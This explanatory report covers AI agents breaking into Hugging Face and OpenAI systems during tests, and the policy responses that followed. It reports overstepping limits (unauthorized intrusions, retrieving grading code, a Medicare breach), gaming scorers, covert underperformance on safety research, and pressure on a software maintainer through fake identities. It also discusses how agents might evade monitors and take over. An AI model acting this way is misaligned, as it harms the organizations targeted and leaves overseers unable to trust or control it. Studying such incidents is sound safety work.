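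Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a group of research computers. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on these computers, changed the settings of evaluations and retrieved private grading code. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down, and the next day its staff connected the activity to the attack that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

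OpenAI took about a week to learn of the break-in, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses. It had also missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the shared service, and security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The staff in charge did not know what the board was for, and the tests resumed three days later.

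### How a test score can lead to a break-in

OpenAI trained these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The score is only a substitute for what the developers want. In a 2016 OpenAI experiment, a program learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there instead of finishing the race, scoring about 20 percent more than human players. Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking.

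Impossible tasks make reward hacking especially attractive. Suppose a scorer gives one point for the right flag and nothing for any other result. An agent that honestly reports that a task is impossible gets zero. An agent that cheats gets zero if the scorer detects the cheating and one point otherwise, so even a 1 percent chance of success makes cheating the better choice. If the scorer gave half a point for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, cheating would be the better choice only if it worked more than half the time. OpenAI says it is expanding this kind of scoring, but somebody must know which tasks are impossible. If incorrect reports also earned half a point, an agent with a 30 percent chance of solving a hard task honestly would do better to report that it was impossible.

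In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, which researchers call instrumental goals, because those things help with almost any goal. A system could therefore seek power even if no developer built in a desire for it. For example, a system pursuing a high score and one pursuing a cure for a disease can both use more information, more computers and more access, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off.

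OpenAI's training records support the first part of this explanation. During a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. The training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents also sent each other unauthorized messages more often. OpenAI thinks these messages began because it had trained models to work in teams on other tasks, and the habit spread to tasks where they were supposed to work alone.

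The July records also contain many examples of agents seeking access and information without a clear use for them. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that other agents' logs might contain something new, and that it had budget to spare. The evidence that agents sought to keep themselves running is weaker. Some agents tried to predict when their computers would restart, since a restart could wipe out their work, but others willingly ended their own runs to help the group, contrary to what a simple drive for self-preservation would produce.

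### What the records show about motives

Investigators can be confident about most of what the agents did, because Hugging Face's logs, OpenAI's logs and the message board all recorded it. They also have the agents' reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. To explain why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

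| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Information about the scorer, or access to it** | 97 |
| **Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts** | 89 |
| **Shared computers or credentials** | 66 |
| **General exploration** | 44 |
| **An assignment from another agent** | 25 |
| **Helping other agents** | 21 |

The labelling model judged that about 60 of the agents were mainly after information about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' attempts. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions. However, the agents already had a way to calculate every flag, so an agent that only wanted the answer could have stopped on the first day. This favours the view that they were after information about the scorer. Both motives are forms of score-seeking, but the agents' sacrifices are harder to explain that way. An agent that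 expected to fail had little to lose by helping, but some agents with large budgets also shared their work when it did nothing for their own task.

Other agents' influence is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not allow it. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead. A different agent wrote that the attack was outside its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and found none that alerted anyone.

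The agents rarely wrote about deceiving people, as opposed to automated checks. But Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to study more than a thousand extremely long records, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The same model ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A model's written reasoning is also not always a complete record of what caused its behaviour.

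OpenAI also decided which dates and questions the investigation covered, and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the American board that investigates plane crashes.

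### The Mythos 5 test and the Medicare breach

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem with a model from another company. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it (Dunton 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters against misuse (Lagonsin 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*).

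The institute said that no harm resulted. After replaying the scenario, it published a follow-up in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. The model attacked no less often when told that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

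The replay matters because mistaking a real target for a simulated one does not explain what Mythos 5 did in it. Nor does that mistake explain what the OpenAI agents did when they wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. Anthropic had reported four other incidents in which this more innocent explanation was available, because Claude reached the open internet during a test after being told that it was in a simulation with no connection.

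In June, before the July break-in, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June.

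All three cases did limited damage. They differ most in how quickly people found out. The British institute was looking for bad behaviour and announced it within about ten days. OpenAI took a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face, and the Australian government did not learn of the breach for months.

### What lasting loss of control would still require

None of these cases meets the stricter definition of loss of control, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Nobody had to fight the agents for control of the computers. Hugging Face removed them by revoking their access, and OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the research model. The cleanup was still expensive, because OpenAI also paused some of its training and delayed its largest planned run.

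The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a lasting loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. To cause one, a system would have to carry out long plans, evade oversight and stop people from taking countermeasures, all at the same time. It would also need computing power that its developers could not cut off. The July break-in is relevant to each of these requirements.

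| Requirement | Evidence from July 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Carrying out long plans** | Agents coordinated for days and passed their notes to successors, but often got in one another's way |
| **Evading oversight** | OpenAI missed the attack for a week, but had not run its best monitors on these tests |
| **Stopping countermeasures** | Agents lost access to Hugging Face and did not regain it |
| **Keeping a supply of computing power** | OpenAI reports no agent that copied the model to outside computers |

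The first row is the biggest change since February. A single agent has a limited budget and disappears when its run ends, but the message board let a project outlive the agents that had started it. The second row is harder to judge. Few of the agents seem to have been trying to hide from people, so we learned little about whether they could. Although the agents did not show that they could resist a shutdown, they hardly tried, so the last two rows need the same caution.

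The February conclusion therefore still holds for a permanent loss of control, but by a smaller margin. It no longer supports the belief that agents need a person to direct them to organize a large attack.

### Security failure or early warning?

Much of the evidence suggests the incident was a security failure that ordinary precautions would have contained. In the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state officials complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. OpenAI itself found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

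California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the failure on 16 November, accusing the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI officials acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details. OpenAI replied that it had published its findings and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

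The state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, but an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

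Cotra, one of the investigators, sees the incident as an early warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she compares it with the known cases of six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or looked up an answer. She writes that the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from those cases to an AI takeover. She thinks that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, on computers the company supplies. The group could tamper with the company's monitoring and influence how the next models turned out, while staff handed over more and more of their work to it.

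Her percentage is an impression, since nobody knows how much a hidden group would require. Such a group would also have to do several things the July agents did not, such as pursue a goal that outlasted any one test and keep its activity secret from people who were looking for it. But two of her observations are hard to dismiss. Agents that worked so hard to fool an imaginary inspector could have put the same effort into fooling real ones, and if a group succeeded at that, the public would get no warning.

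OpenAI accepts both readings. It lists the safeguards it should have had and calls the incident a "warning shot". The safeguards may protect less than the figures suggest. If a hundredfold reduction had applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained. A single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first flaw in Hugging Face's systems. Monitoring would have caught the July agents because they wrote their plans down openly and left nearly all their records intact. It would be less reliable against agents that had learned to falsify their records well, a skill the July agents were practising.

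## Proposals to prevent loss of control

OpenAI could stop the agents behind the July break-in by shutting down its tests. A much more capable system might prevent people from shutting it down, so the most drastic proposal is to build no such system until researchers know how to control it. Less drastic proposals are to work on the control problem while companies keep building, to put legal duties on those companies, or to prepare society to withstand AI that misbehaves.

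### The October 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be safe and controllable. More than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the political left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety. A 2023 open letter had asked only for a pause, as one signatory of the 2025 statement notes in Asia Times. An accompanying poll, quoted in the discussion of plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), found that 64 percent wanted superhuman AI to wait for proof of safety, while 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development.

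The statement does not specify how governments would enforce a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offer a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute's leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

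### What the draft treaty would ban

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the amount of computation used in training, measured in single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. Miotti and Wasil had proposed a similar limit in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
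| **Up to 10²²** | No approval needed |
| **10²² to 10²⁴** | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| **Over 10²⁴** | Banned |
| **Over 10²³, to retrain a model older than the treaty** | Banned |

The limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, took three times as many operations to train as the ban would allow. Companies could keep running the models they already have, and a technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

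The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, so inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work.

The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

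### Catching a government that cheats

Every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility within 120 days. Inspectors there could measure power use and rerun some of the declared work. They could also require slow cables between the chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Tracking new chips from the factory is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors.

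A government might still hide some chips. The table shows how hard Scher and colleagues think a hidden cluster would be to find, and how long the cluster would need for two training runs at the chip speed they assume.

| Hidden H100 chips | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | Low | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| **1,000** | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
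| **10,000** | Probably good | 1 day | 3 years |
| **100,000** | Very good | 3 hours | 4 months |

A government with 1,000 hidden chips could exceed the limit in less than two weeks. But the limit includes a wide safety margin, and the largest models need far more computation than it allows. Inspections would therefore catch a big secret project much more reliably than a small violation. That is good enough only as long as dangerous AI requires a big project.

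A country that refused to join the treaty would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions. If it still approached superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt" the work. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a nuclear war, and the attackers might have misjudged how close the project was to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider a single rogue superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear exchange, which would make the risk of attacking easier to justify. For anyone less certain of this comparison, enforcement would be one of the treaty's main dangers.

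### Algorithms that need less computing

Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen unregistered chips could then train it in a week. The technical body could lower the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers to enforce them, which Scher and colleagues consider both wrong and impractical.

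This is why the proposal includes a ban on research. The ban would have to work extremely well, because even a 26 percent annual improvement in efficiency would produce the hundredfold gain in 20 years. A single breakthrough could also use up several years of the margin. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress.

A more immediate problem is that the draft lets existing models run because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what finished models were doing, which is much harder. Anthropic's chief executive describes this as having begun, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly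 because it helps to build its successors (Amodei, 2026). A halt that began now would need stricter rules than the draft contains.

### Benefits forgone and power concentrated

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The treaty would still allow existing models and specialized medical AI, but they might find cures more slowly than a more general system would.

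A high estimate of the danger is not enough to justify a halt, because the case also depends on how much the halt would reduce that danger. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 15 million more deaths. A 10 percent risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. Removing the whole risk would therefore justify a delay of up to 53 years, while cutting it from 10 to 8 percent would justify up to about 11. These numbers are invented, and anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay.

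The treaty would also give great power to the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council, each with a veto over the technical body. Either could refuse to approve another country's medium-sized training run, perhaps to protect its own companies. Monitoring AI researchers could also help a government control other scientists, and an American court might find that a ban on publishing AI research violates the First Amendment.

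Scher and colleagues reply that racing ahead would concentrate power much more than a treaty would, since between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less convincing to someone who doubts that, because the treaty would create new powers whether or not anyone was about to build one.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

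The draft borrows heavily from nuclear arms control. AI chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, and a 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, much as the draft caps training runs. These examples show that rival governments can accept intrusive inspections and numerical limits.

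These precedents are weaker evidence that a halt would succeed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built bombs. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it might not survive one superintelligence. AI algorithms also improve much faster than methods of turning uranium into a bomb, and an AI model can be copied onto a hard drive, unlike a warhead. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because they were difficult to detect, but the AI treaty could not make a similar exception for research, since research would undermine its other limits. Scher and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that precedent shows such a plan can be put into effect, not that it will work.

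### Alignment research, and whether AI can do it

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Supporters of a halt want to allow more time for this work, but many researchers think it can succeed while development continues. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone, and compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models fail in more instructive ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

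*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI responded when staff using a model built for long tasks saw it take unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Learning from failures in this way works when people notice the first failure and can recover from it.

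Companies also hope to give much of the alignment research to AI. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI too weak to be dangerous may be too weak to solve the problem, while a stronger one may itself need aligning. A model may also do worse work when the research concerns safety. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16 percent of graded items when coding tasks were framed as capabilities research, but only about 10 percent when matched tasks were framed as safety research. The model did not disclose its weaker performance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

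The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The gap in Astra grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

If a laboratory had 16 good safety ideas and a model like Astra made only ten of them work, the laboratory would wrongly discard six but could still use the other ten. A model that falsely reported success would do more harm, because the laboratory might rely on a safeguard that does not work. Researchers can reduce both problems by presenting the same task under different descriptions, as OpenAI did, and by favouring results that are easy to check. For example, they can test a monitor against sabotage they planted themselves. They have no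 equally direct test of whether a model would still obey people once it was able to overpower them.

### Legal duties in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

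Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt in the July break-in, and the agents mainly tried to fool a test's scorer, so a company could argue that it need not report a similar attack.

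The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. The chapter names loss of control as a risk that companies must assess. Companies must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if nobody is injured. The European Commission can fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market. However, the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, and the July attack came largely from a research model that OpenAI had not released.

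Both systems make it harder for a company to hide a danger, and give regulators evidence they could use to write stricter rules. But both let companies write much of their own safety plans, and neither limits how fast the industry as a whole develops AI. SB 53 also may not last. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws. Congress had not enacted the framework by July.

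### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that the world must prepare for a sudden superintelligence. They compare AI with electricity, which transformed the economy over decades because factories had to reorganize around it. They expect hospitals, banks and governments to adopt AI slowly for the same reason, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This would give people time to find and correct problems.

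Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's abilities from its power. A system that plans well can do little damage if it has no access to bank accounts or weapons, so they argue that organizations should give AI only the access it needs, monitor it, and keep ways to shut it off. They doubt that developers can build safety entirely into a model. A criminal's request for a marketing email can look the same as a legitimate one, but an email filter can still catch the fraud. They prefer building resilience through such defenses to restricting who may build AI. Restrictions, they argue, would leave control to a few companies or governments and could fail completely if one model leaked.

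The July break-in supports part of their case, since better isolation and monitoring would probably have contained it. But it began in a company's internal tests, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks did not prevent it. Scher and colleagues add that attackers may get new tools before defenders have repaired every system, and that some weapons, perhaps engineered germs, may always be harder to stop than to use.

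Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the disagreement. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, they and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agreed that alignment is unsolved, that companies should be more transparent, and that very strong general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The main remaining dispute is whether companies will build and deploy such AI that soon. A decades-long halt would be a very expensive precaution if they do not, but efforts to build resilience may come too late if they do.

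### Company leaders ask for a slowdown

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began to support slower development. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", while OpenAI wanted democratic governments to set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In late July, after the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). One signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in *Pacing consensus*, Sloan, 2026).

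Amodei published his own plan on 12 September. He feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as the one in July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. He also proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably to the plan.

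In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He instead proposes laws that would require testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Scher and colleagues also think it would be futile for America to stop alone, since the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They conclude that a treaty must include China from the start.

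*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks why the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. This is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the pace, though it does not make the danger any less real.

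### The antitrust suit and the White House accord

Six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public replies by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which made their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. But according to the race argument, a company that slows down alone falls behind, and the July statement had acknowledged the same pressure.

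The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement and did not merely express similar opinions in public. If they can, good intentions may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Sharing safety research carries less legal risk than agreeing to delay product releases.

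A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid this problem. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver" for safety talks, and Altman replied that the work need not wait for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Audits could reveal that a company is cutting corners, but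 the accord does not remove the company's reason to do so.

### The forecasts behind the urgency

The time available for these proposals depends on how soon AI can improve itself without much human help. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, whose authors all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now give AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

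Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. This is more relevant than a test score, but the company's pace may not last if its researchers run short of chips or ideas. The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster had already moved the date for an earlier milestone, the automation of programming at a leading company, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Large revisions within a year are a reason to distrust any exact date, near or distant.

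Even a forecast that is wrong by several years would leave little time to negotiate a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of intermittent talks to agree on START, their 1991 treaty to cut nuclear arsenals, even though they already knew how to count the weapons. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information and building trust. The United States and China have taken one such step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
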